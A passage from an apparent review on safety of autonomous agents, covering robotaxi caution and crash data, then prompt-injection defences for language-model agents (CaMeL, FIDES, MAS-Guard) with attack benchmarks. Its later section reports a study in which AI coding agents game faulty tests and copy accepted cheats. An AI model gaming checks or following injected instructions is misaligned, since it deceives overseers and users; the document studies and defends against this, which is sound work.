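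The prediction depends on whether pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless, a condition that The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* takes from his paper. Suppose all cars look alike and one human driver in a hundred would drive on. If a share s of the cars are driverless and always give way, q is (1 − s)/100, which falls below 1 in 10,000 only when more than 99% of cars are driverless. But if people can recognise driverless cars, they can take advantage of the first one on the road. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise because they have a large sensor dome on the roof.

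Braking distance also limits how much pedestrians can exploit a car's caution. A car travelling at 11 metres per second (40 kilometres per hour) that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop. If someone steps out 10 metres ahead, q is close to 1, whatever the car's designers intended.

People learn how drivers behave in a particular place. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents walk calmly through traffic while tourists hesitate and then dash. Thousands of cars running the same software should be easier to learn than thousands of individual drivers, because what a pedestrian learns about one car applies to all of them.

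People may not exploit what they have learned. Habit, politeness or fear of a malfunction could keep them on the kerb even when they would gain by crossing. Trautman mentions only one customer who kept blocking the robot, but he wasn't counting such people, and customers had nothing to gain by blocking it. A good test would send cars that drive identically, some of them marked as driverless, past the same crossing and compare the gaps pedestrians accept.

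The pedestrian's best choice in the game flips at a threshold, which also gives a reason for the sudden changes of mind that the 2025 methods for updating safety margins handle badly. If q falls from 2 in 10,000 to zero, waiting is no longer worthwhile for any pedestrian. Pedestrians could not measure so small a change, but they might learn of it from a news story.

### Measuring exploitability

*Exploitability* measures how much an agent can lose to an opponent who targets its weaknesses. Wu and colleagues define it for zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss:

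exploitability(π) = V* − min over π_o of J(π, π_o)

Here π is the agent's policy, π_o is the opponent's, and J is the agent's average score when the two meet. V* is the *value* of the game, the highest score a policy can guarantee against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, V* is 0. A player who chooses at random has an exploitability of 0, while one who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who knows this can win every round with paper.

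Other drivers can exploit a car that always yields, just as an opponent can exploit a player who always chooses rock. The formula doesn't apply directly to the crossing game, because a collision hurts both sides. It does apply to Wu and colleagues' contest between four-legged robots, published in September 2026. Their robot trains with its safety filter in place. In about a third of the training games, its opponent is an earlier version of one of the players, with preference given to versions that win about half their games. The robot can therefore learn what its own filter does when an opponent crowds it, and how to avoid those positions. Feints and sudden turns appeared earlier in training than with other methods.

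Nobody can try every possible opponent, so the researchers estimated exploitability from a simulated tournament. It included their method, four other ways of training a safe robot, and the same four with the filter added afterwards. They trained each of the nine methods five times, and each played 31,200 games. Neither side has an advantage in this game, so V* is 0. The estimate is therefore the net win rate (wins minus losses, as a share of all games) of the strongest opponent in the tournament. It was 0.11 against their robot and between 0.54 and 0.75 against the others. Leaving draws aside, the strongest opponent beat their robot in just over 55% of games and beat the most exploitable one in about 88%.

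These estimates are probably too low, because an opponent trained to beat one particular robot might do better than any in the tournament. But the robot also held up against reckless opponents without filters, which the theorem about perfect filters doesn't cover. This matters because there is rarely a guarantee that other agents will play safely.

The same team's tests with a human opponent show that a robot can be safe and still easy to exploit. One comparison robot, trained to keep its safety violations within a budget, committed none in ten rounds of defending its line, but it never stopped the human. It moved passively across the field and left the way open. The robot trained with a filter committed one violation in ten rounds and held the line in seven. The contrast is clear, although ten rounds are too few to estimate the rates reliably.

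The human also adapted to the robot. Against the filtered defender, the human's top speed averaged 2.4 metres a second, compared with 1.1 to 2.1 against the other defenders. An opponent has little reason to try hard against a weak robot, so a test against a relaxed opponent can make the robot look safer than it is.

Blaming a collision on whichever side was closing in faster makes this easier for the robot, because an opponent cannot win by charging at it. At a crosswalk, the car tends to get the blame even if the pedestrian walks straight at it, so a policy trained under the robots' rule would need retraining.

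### Waymo becomes more assertive

For years, Waymo's cars in San Francisco gave way to almost everyone. Bindley (2025) describes in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* how they let the other car go first at stop signs and made room for anyone who wanted to pull in. One regular passenger avoided taking them downtown after getting stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car.

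Waymo has since tried to make the cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, one of its product directors, told Bindley that the change was necessary for the service to grow on San Francisco's busy streets, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. The cars will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Some of the new behaviour is less welcome. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn, and a Waymo startled a pedestrian by accelerating as soon as he had passed its front bumper. Waymo says that it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road, but that the rules sometimes conflict.

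In Highways News' *Driverless taxis “beginning to react like humans” in San Francisco*, a Waymo representative also says that the team expected a trade-off between assertiveness and safety but found none, because an assertive car does what other drivers expect. This is plausible. Drivers assume that the car ahead will go when it has a clear road and the right of way, so a car that stops for no visible reason, out of caution towards the people in front, can create a hazard for the people behind.

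In the crossing game, assertive driving works by raising the pedestrian's estimate of q. But a car that will never knowingly hit anyone can only bluff, and pedestrians may learn that too. The car can still avoid waiting unnecessarily when nobody is in danger, for example by taking its turn at a stop sign. This doesn't require the monitor to allow more risk, as long as the check behind the driving software stays the same.

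Cutting the safety margins themselves is different because it trades safety for speed. An observer on the street cannot easily tell which of the two a company has done. One of Bindley's passengers says the cars now pass other vehicles more closely than a human driver would, so at least some of the margins may have shrunk.

### The road record by type of crash

If Waymo's assumptions about others were badly wrong, its crash record should show it. Waymo bases its analysis on the crash reports that US operators of automated cars must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It compares its cars with human-driven passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, using police-reported crashes and mileage. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figures for human drivers because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the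 police. The analysis leaves out freeways.

The overall reduction of 82% hides large differences. The table covers injury crashes through June 2026:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
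| Following from an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The reduction in Waymo's crashes is largest for those that involve no other road user, and smallest where another driver is most likely to have made the decisive mistake. Front-to-rear crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Intersections are partly an exception, because the reduction there is larger than this pattern suggests, even though other drivers run red lights. Perhaps a car that watches in all directions can often see such a driver coming and wait.

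The airbag figures also suggest that other vehicles usually ran into the Waymo. In about five out of six Waymo crashes that set off an airbag, only the airbags in other vehicles deployed. For human drivers, the share is about a third. Frontal airbags mostly protect people in the vehicle that does the hitting.

Waymo also simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The difference roughly indicates how much still depends on the other driver when the controlled car drives well.

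Waymo's front-to-rear figure combines crashes in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead with crashes in which another driver hit the Waymo from behind. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) separate the two in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read 736 reports of crashes with highly automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymos over about 50 million miles.

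In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into a Waymo from behind 13 times, 40% below the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% fewer to 3% more. So Waymo's caution did not lead other drivers to hit its cars from behind often, and may have helped prevent such crashes, although 13 are too few to be sure. Phoenix may be an exception. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analysed 56.7 million miles in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* and, according to ScienceBlog, found that other drivers there hit Waymos from behind slightly more often than expected.

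The Waymo was standing still before 28 of the 64 crashes. Many of these would count as successes by the standard of passive safety, even though anyone inside the car was still in a crash.

Waymo's human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.49. They remove the minor Waymo crashes that a human driver would not have reported, rather than adding unreported human crashes, so their human and Waymo rates are both lower. Their 81% reduction in injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's, which makes the overall result hard to dismiss, even though their decisions about which crashes to keep were subjective. Some of the reduction has little to do with driving, since almost half of the Waymos in their sample had nobody inside to injure. The human benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't measure how well a careful person drives.

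### What a crash rate can show about assumptions

The record shows that a cautious car can do well among drivers it cannot control, at least on city streets, but it gives much less information about which assumptions made this possible. A crash rate depends on how everyone nearby reacts as well as how the whole car performs. Other drivers may leave extra room around a car with a dome on its roof, or may tailgate it because it annoys them, and the crash totals would not show either.

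The figures also pool every version of Waymo's software, so they cannot show how assertive driving affected safety. When Bindley wrote in December 2025, the company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. By June 2026 the figure was 95%, which does not suggest harm. But the newer figure is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58, so one or two more would change it noticeably. To isolate the effect, Waymo would have to run cautious and assertive versions on the same streets in the same months.

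Crash counts are even less useful for detecting exploitation, because exploitation mainly causes delays. Seven injured pedestrians instead of 93 is consistent with people waiting for the cars or routinely walking out in front of them. Any crashes that exploitation does cause may be counted in another category. If a Waymo brakes for a pedestrian and the driver behind hits it, Teoh and colleagues count a rear-end crash, not a pedestrian crash. Data on hard braking and on delays at crossings would be more informative.

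### Closed lanes and police cars

Waymo began opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped the freeway rides and recalled the software in 3,871 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

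The second cause is a failure of the kind of caution most of the methods described so far try to produce. A car that prioritizes keeping clear of nearby vehicles may treat a coned-off lane as free space, even though there may be workers on foot further along. In the monitor's terms, the failure set F was incomplete or had the wrong priorities. The new software ranks construction zones above other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. This is sensible, but slowing down on a freeway makes the car rely more on the driver behind it, and no fixed ranking will be right every time. For example, a car that can avoid a pile-up only by entering an empty closed lane should probably enter it.

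All the cars had the new software by the end of June. Waymo resumed freeway rides on 29 July, first in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reports. On 5 November, three driverless Waymos entered another construction zone in California. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city that had them. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) quotes the department's reason, an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into active construction zones. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

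None of these events would have counted against Waymo in its crash comparison, which excludes freeways and records only collisions. Neither the recall report nor the department's statement attributes them to assertive driving, but the incident with the patrol cars shows a difficulty with it. A car should go round a delivery truck that blocks its lane but not a police car that blocks it on purpose, and the two manoeuvres can look much alike to software that treats other vehicles as moving obstacles. A monitor that only checks distances would approve both. To reject the second, it needs to recognise that some of the other agents have the authority to direct the car.

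## Guarding one language-model agent among outside agents

Almost any message can redirect a language-model agent, because the agent reads an outside program's text in the same way as its user's instructions. For example, a message from a seller's agent can change what a buyer's agent is trying to do. By contrast, few vehicles have the authority to direct a robotaxi, and a driver who swerves changes the situation the car must handle but not its software's goal.

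In principle, the theorem about fallbacks from the first section covers this case, because it holds however bad the controlled agent's proposals are. The difficulty is in checking the agent's actions. A monitor can use positions and speeds to detect that a car is about to hit someone, but a $40 payment looks the same whether the user asked for it or a seller's message prompted it. The monitor therefore needs information about where the reasons for an action came from, as well as the action itself.

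*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security research, divides the route from message to action into three stages. The agent forms beliefs from what it reads, turns them into an intention, and then needs permission from the host system to act. Many systems set permissions once, when the agent logs in. But an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to look for password-reset links, depending on the text it has just read.

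They also prove that no program can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. This matters less to a runtime monitor than it may seem, since the monitor can block a forbidden action when the agent attempts it. Permitted actions with a bad purpose are the harder problem. For these, Shi and colleagues propose dividing trust by risk:

(trust in the agent's beliefs × trust in its intention) / risk of the action

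The system allows an action if the ratio is above a high threshold, refuses it if the ratio is below a low one, and asks a person if it is in between. Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 1.5, and a payment has a risk of 0.4. If both trust scores are 0.9, the ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.4, or about 2, and the agent pays. If an unverified message lowers trust in the agent's beliefs to 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.4, or about 1.1, and the system asks the user. The trust scores are the weak point. A robot's belief filter can update from a measured speed, but a message contains nothing so easy to measure.

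The other agent's internal steps may also be hidden. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent *instrumentable* if a guardrail can inspect and stop its tool calls and messages while it runs. An *opaque agent* exposes only its requests and responses. The buyer's own agent is normally instrumentable and the seller's is opaque.

### Treating every outside message as data

Messages have no physical limits, but the worst-case approach can still work if the monitor restricts what a message can influence, whatever its wording. This approach mainly targets *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent will read.

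CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools, such as email or payment.
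3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values passed to it and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose a user asks for a printer cartridge for under $50, delivered by Friday, from a named shop. The agent's plan is to ask the shop for a quote, have the quarantined model extract a price and date, and pay the shop if both are acceptable. Whatever the shop's agent writes, it can affect only the price and date. It can't add a payment to the plan or change who receives the money.

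The labels are needed because a plan can be sound and still use bad data. In one of Nikolaou and colleagues' examples, the agent looks up Bob's email address in a chat channel and then sends him the time of a meeting. Someone who can write in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, but can post a different address. The label records that the address came from an untrusted source, so a policy can stop the message. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports tests of CaMeL with and without these policies. With the model MiMo-v2.5, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded without the policies, and none succeeded with them.

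This guarantee holds if the user and the tools are trustworthy, the labels are right and the policies cover the actions that matter. It requires no assumptions about the seller. It doesn't cover a seller who fails to deliver, because the plan still runs as intended. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a related weakness in agents that operate a computer. False data can steer the program into a branch that is part of the plan but that the user would not have wanted in this case.

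Labels cannot help when the user tells the agent to read a document and do what it says, because the document then has the user's authority. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that a few attacks still counted as successes against four independently designed systems. In some, the agent made a payment that such a document requested. In the others, it quoted hotel reviews word for word during a travel task, and the benchmark counted the quotation alone as a successful attack. The paper attributes these cases to a limit of the whole approach rather than a weakness of any one design.

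CaMeL writes its plan before acting, so another program can check the plan first. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the plan into a finite set of states and use a *model checker*, a tool that examines every path through them. For the purchasing agent, a rule might forbid payment before the seller confirms the delivery terms. If a path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path, and the privileged model can repair the plan before the agent contacts anyone. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

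### Labels for an agent that has to adapt

A fixed plan suits a purchase at a listed price better than a negotiation, where each step depends on the last reply. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the agent choose each step as it goes.

Every piece of data in FIDES has a label for trust and a label for secrecy. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind, so anything derived partly from untrusted text is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

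Two rules use these labels. The agent may take an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. It may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. Designers can require one rule or both, depending on the tool.

An ordinary agent would soon get stuck under these rules because a single untrusted email in its conversation would make every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the user wants three emails forwarded to a colleague, the agent can pass the variable to the messaging tool without reading the emails. If the user wants a summary, a separate model without tools writes it and puts it in another variable. The emails can still corrupt the summary but cannot change who receives it.

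Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the text. Costa and colleagues give the example of checking whether an email asks for a meeting and, if it does, adding the meeting to a calendar. The separate model answers yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. One bit is too little to contain an instruction, so a designer may decide to let the answer influence the calendar. The purchasing agent could use the same method to check whether a seller accepts returns. The planner can also read a whole variable, but its decisions count as untrusted from then on.

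Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, travel service, bank and Slack workspace, and a set of planted instructions to resist. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES without its policy checks let 21 through, and with the checks it let none through. The share of ordinary tasks completed when nobody was attacking shows the price:

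| | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding the untrusted text lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise prevent, except among the travel tasks, where the rules allowed most tools anyway and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Better models won't recover all the lost tasks, because many bank tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks these by design.

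In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, as an experimental feature.

### How much work the strict designs prevent

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness differ widely. Its designers, Debenedetti and colleagues, reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, adapted the released code and found that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. A competitor's adaptation may understate CaMeL's performance, but *The LLMbda Calculus* also found a steep loss of useful work once the policies were turned on. For agents that operate a computer, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that a similar two-model design kept at most 57% of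 the performance of large commercial models.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair to the strict designs. In practice, an agent without labels often has to ask a person for approval before every consequential action, whereas a labelled agent asks only when a policy check fails. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent needed about 48 approvals over the tasks it completed. Adding labels and checks reduced this to 32, and FIDES needed 19, while the number of tasks completed stayed similar. When no approvals were allowed, the ordinary agent completed 24% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50%.

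Their own agent, Prudentia, adds to FIDES by telling the planner which rules apply, so the planner can avoid breaking them. This raised the share of tasks completed without help to 59%. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If a harmless email contains ten jobs, the user answers once instead of ten times. These counts assume that the person always judges correctly. People who get too many requests start approving them without reading them, which is another reason to ask rarely.

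Negotiation is probably a hard case for all these designs. In most of the AgentDojo office tasks, the planner can choose the sequence of steps without seeing any outside text. When an agent bargains, nearly every step depends on what the other side has just written, so the monitor must reduce replies to a few fixed facts, ask the user often, or let untrusted text influence the decisions.

### Protection that stops at the next agent

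When one agent passes work to another, protecting each agent separately can leave the handoff unprotected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, all running CaMeL, in which a coordinator gets facts from a database agent and passes them to a notification agent. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but it included a summary of them in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so text from the database could direct its actions.

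Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the other carries outside values and their labels, so the receiving agent's planner never reads those values. On MultiAgentDojo, their extension of AgentDojo to several agents, the attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the two channels. Since CaMeL on each agent already stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks, the extra protocol matters mainly against an attacker who targets the gap. The protocol also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly with the strongest models.

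When the agents have different owners, this protection works in only one direction. The buyer can put everything the seller's agent writes into its own data channel without the seller's cooperation. But the buyer cannot make the seller's agent handle the buyer's messages the same way, so a third party could obtain anything confidential in them. As in Brorholt and colleagues' line of cars, the guarantee does not extend past an agent that lacks the protection.

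### Judging each message

A monitor can also use another language model to judge whether a message or action is acceptable. This suits negotiation better, because the agent may read what the other side writes. But the judge can be wrong, so this method provides a measured error rate rather than a proof.

MAS-Guard, which Kachuee and colleagues at Oracle AI published in October 2026, combines such judges with fixed rules. For agents that its owner can instrument, a local layer checks whether the user's message is an attempt to override the agent's rules, whether text from a tool contains instructions aimed at the agent, and whether an action that changes something fits what the user asked for. Gemma-4-26B, a separate and fairly small model, makes these judgements.

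A system layer checks the messages between agents, including opaque agents. For each role, the owner writes a contract called an *Agent Charter*. It states the agent's purpose, the formats it may send and receive, the kinds of content and topics it must avoid, and the abilities it may use. A charter could forbid the purchasing agent to mention the user's spending limit. Another file lists which agents may contact each other. Ordinary code checks routes, formats and abilities, and a language model judges the topics.

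Each check can lead to one of four interventions:

- *Allow* lets the message or action through.
- *Reflect* sends the agent an explanation so that it can correct itself.
- *Confirm* waits for the user's approval.
- *Block* stops the message or action.

If several checks disagree, MAS-Guard applies the strictest intervention. It tells its local judges to allow an event when in doubt, and it lets the event through if the checks take too long (45 seconds in the tests). A robot's monitor would brake in that case. Letting the event through keeps the work moving, but MAS-Guard gives no protection when its judges are too slow.

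Kachuee and colleagues tested it on six benchmarks with 6,615 attacks and 1,850 ordinary tasks. The table gives attack success rates with GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, as the acting agent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | No guardrail | MAS-Guard | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACIArena | Harmful instructions spreading between agents | 24.0% | 11.0% | 1.2% |
| TAMAS | Compromised, colluding or impersonated agents | 7.6% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
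| AgentLeak | Private data leaking at work | 23.1% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| OmniLeak | Database records leaking through other agents | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OverThink | Text that wastes a single agent's effort | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASB | A single agent misusing tools | 44.6% | 13.2% | 39.3% |
| **All attacks** | | **27.1%** | **4.8%** | **8.2%** |
| **Ordinary tasks completed** | | **50.0%** | **48.4%** | **43.3%** |

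With two other acting models, the rate fell from 30.6% to 4.2% for Muse-Glimmer-30B and from 30.9% to 8.8% for Grok-4.3. The loss of ordinary work was small with all three models. MAS-Guard had the lowest overall attack success rate of the nine defences tested.

FIDES does worse than MAS-Guard on both safety and usefulness in the totals largely because of the two benchmarks that have only one agent. On the four benchmarks with several agents, weighted by their number of cases, attacks succeeded 5.0% of the time against MAS-Guard and 1.4% against FIDES, and the two completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks (41% and 40%). FIDES lost most of its useful work on OverThink, where an agent answers questions from retrieved documents, and most of its safety on ASB, where some attacks arrive in the user's own message, which FIDES trusts by design. Oracle's team also built its own version of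 FIDES, and describes hidden variables and restricted queries but not the policy checks that Costa and colleagues needed to stop every attack.

FIDES was also safer on the multi-agent tests as a whole with the other two models, although it completed noticeably fewer ordinary tasks with Grok-4.3. On TAMAS, however, FIDES was not safer with any of the models. Some agents in TAMAS are compromised or impersonate others, and a charter can catch an agent that steps outside its role even when its messages contain no planted instruction.

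### Which checks still work on an opaque agent

The team also switched off parts of MAS-Guard to see what each contributed, again with GPT-5.6-Terra. Without any checks, 27.1% of attacks succeeded. The fixed rules alone lowered the success rate only to 26.4%, since most attacks used permitted routes and formats. The rate was 21.7% with only the topic judge and 7.8% with only the local layer. Combining the local layer and the topic judge lowered it to 5.1%, and adding the fixed rules lowered it to 4.8%.

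On the four multi-agent benchmarks, the system layer helped more than the local layer, which seemed to contribute most in the figures above. The system layer alone lowered the rate from 14.0% to 5.1%, almost as far as all the checks together, while the local layer alone lowered it to 10.8%. This is the better result for anyone who deals with opaque agents, because the local layer cannot run inside them. In one case, a person who claimed to be a director expanded a request about one student's quiz to cover every student's records. The local layer let this through, and the topic judge stopped it.

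A real opaque agent would be harder to guard than these tests suggest, because in some of them the system layer could also see the agents' tool calls. Kachuee and colleagues acknowledge that planted instructions, corrupted memory and tool use inside an opaque agent may go unseen, and that checking its messages cannot undo what it has already done. If the seller's agent passes a customer's address to an advertiser, its replies to the buyer can look normal. A monitor can prevent this harm only by withholding the address or sending it as late as possible.

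The charters also drew on information that owners will seldom have. The team wrote them with the help of a language model, using each benchmark's documentation and sample cases. For AgentLeak, a program listed exactly which facts the agent was allowed to share in each task, so the judge only had to enforce the list. A user who sends an agent to buy something rarely writes such a list.

The low attack rates also come from tests with fixed sets of attacks, but a determined attacker would adapt. Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which attackers got past one combination of trained defences every time, and past twelve other defences with similar ease. MAS-Guard might do better, but these tests cannot show whether it would. The team keeps the exact wording of its judges' instructions private to make evasion harder.

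### The cost of distrust

A guardrail that flags more messages as suspect does not necessarily stop more attacks. AgentDoG, another of the defences in Oracle's comparison, evaluates an agent's whole sequence of steps. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 50.0% to 25.5%, but 13.0% of attacks succeeded, almost three times the rate with MAS-Guard.

In a group of agents, one needless block can make a task fail even if the agents carry out every later step correctly. In one test, a user asked for the departments of five employees and authorised emailing the answer to the company's auditors. AgentDoG-1.5, a newer version, allowed the database query but blocked the message passing the result to the next agent. The email still went out, with a note that the data were unavailable. MAS-Guard allowed this task, but elsewhere its topic judge wrongly blocked a document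 request that contained only permitted facts.

None of the six benchmarks has an assistant bargain with another party's agent, a setting where secrecy and useful work conflict more directly. Suppose the user will pay at most $45. The seller's agent asks for $50, which the assistant refuses, and then for $44, which it accepts. No message mentioned the limit, but the seller now knows that it is probably between $44 and $50 and can use that in the next sale.

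FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak. Its proof covers *explicit secrecy*, which stops secret data from passing directly into a message, but others can still infer it from what the agent does. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that covers both, but rejected it because an agent that had read anything secret could then do almost nothing that outsiders might see. In the example, the buyer's agent would have to bargain the same way whatever the user's limit was. If it never paid more than $30, it would reveal nothing about the limit, but it would lose every deal with a seller who needs between $30 and $45.

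A monitor could at least reduce how much the buyer's agent reveals about the buyer's price limit. If the limit is one of 64 whole-dollar amounts, and the agent truthfully answers whether it would pay a given price, six well-chosen questions are enough to find it. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining amounts. A monitor that permits only three answers leaves eight amounts possible, but it also ends some negotiations that would have succeeded on the fourth answer.

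### Cheating that spreads

An outside agent can also lead the controlled agent to misbehave by example, without sending it any instruction. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, each a single session of a model. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, so no correct solution could pass every test. The agents were told not to write code only to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the problem, or they could cheat by making the faulty test pass.

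When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their teammates' code, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. In a further experiment, Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

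Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid's main explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. The record also showed agents a working method that they might not have found alone, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too.

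To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and had one agent in each cheat from the start. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the spread depended on the task. On another problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

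The models also differed a great deal. About four fifths of the agents were sessions of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The 94% is therefore not a general rate for language models, but it shows that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will cheat among other agents.

A monitor that ignores whether its agent has just seen an accepted cheat will misjudge its own performance. Suppose it catches 90% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest work. If its agent cheats 7% of the time, 0.7% of all submissions are cheats that get through, and about four in ten alarms are false. If the agent has just seen an accepted cheat and now cheats 94% of the time, 9.4% of submissions are cheats that get through, and almost every alarm is real. The monitor's detection and false-positive rates are the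 same in both cases, but it should intervene on much weaker evidence in the second. To do so, it has to track what its agent has read as well as what the agent does.

Judges that look for planted instructions would probably miss this influence, because a teammate's code contains no instructions to other agents. A CaMeL-style design could hide the code from the planner, but then the agent couldn't learn from its teammates, which is usually why they share a record.

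Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. In teams where one member had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 did after one warning in the team's chat, and 2 did after two. Once the record had accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The owner of a single agent can do this only for records it controls, and seldom for those it shares with other owners.

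That owner can always start a new session. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. A monitor could therefore start a new session after the agent sees a cheat, just as a robot's monitor switches to a fallback, though the new session would lose whatever the notes leave out.

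## Enforcing rules where agents meet

In software, one agent's action often has no effect on another until the other accepts it. A payment request moves no money until the payer's system pays it, and a hotel booking doesn't exist until the hotel's system records it. The receiving system can therefore enforce an agreed rule by rejecting every action that breaks it, without predicting what the sender will do or having information about who built it. This approach suits software much better than robots, because a physical action can affect someone who hasn't accepted it, as when a car hits a pedestrian.

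### Who runs the check

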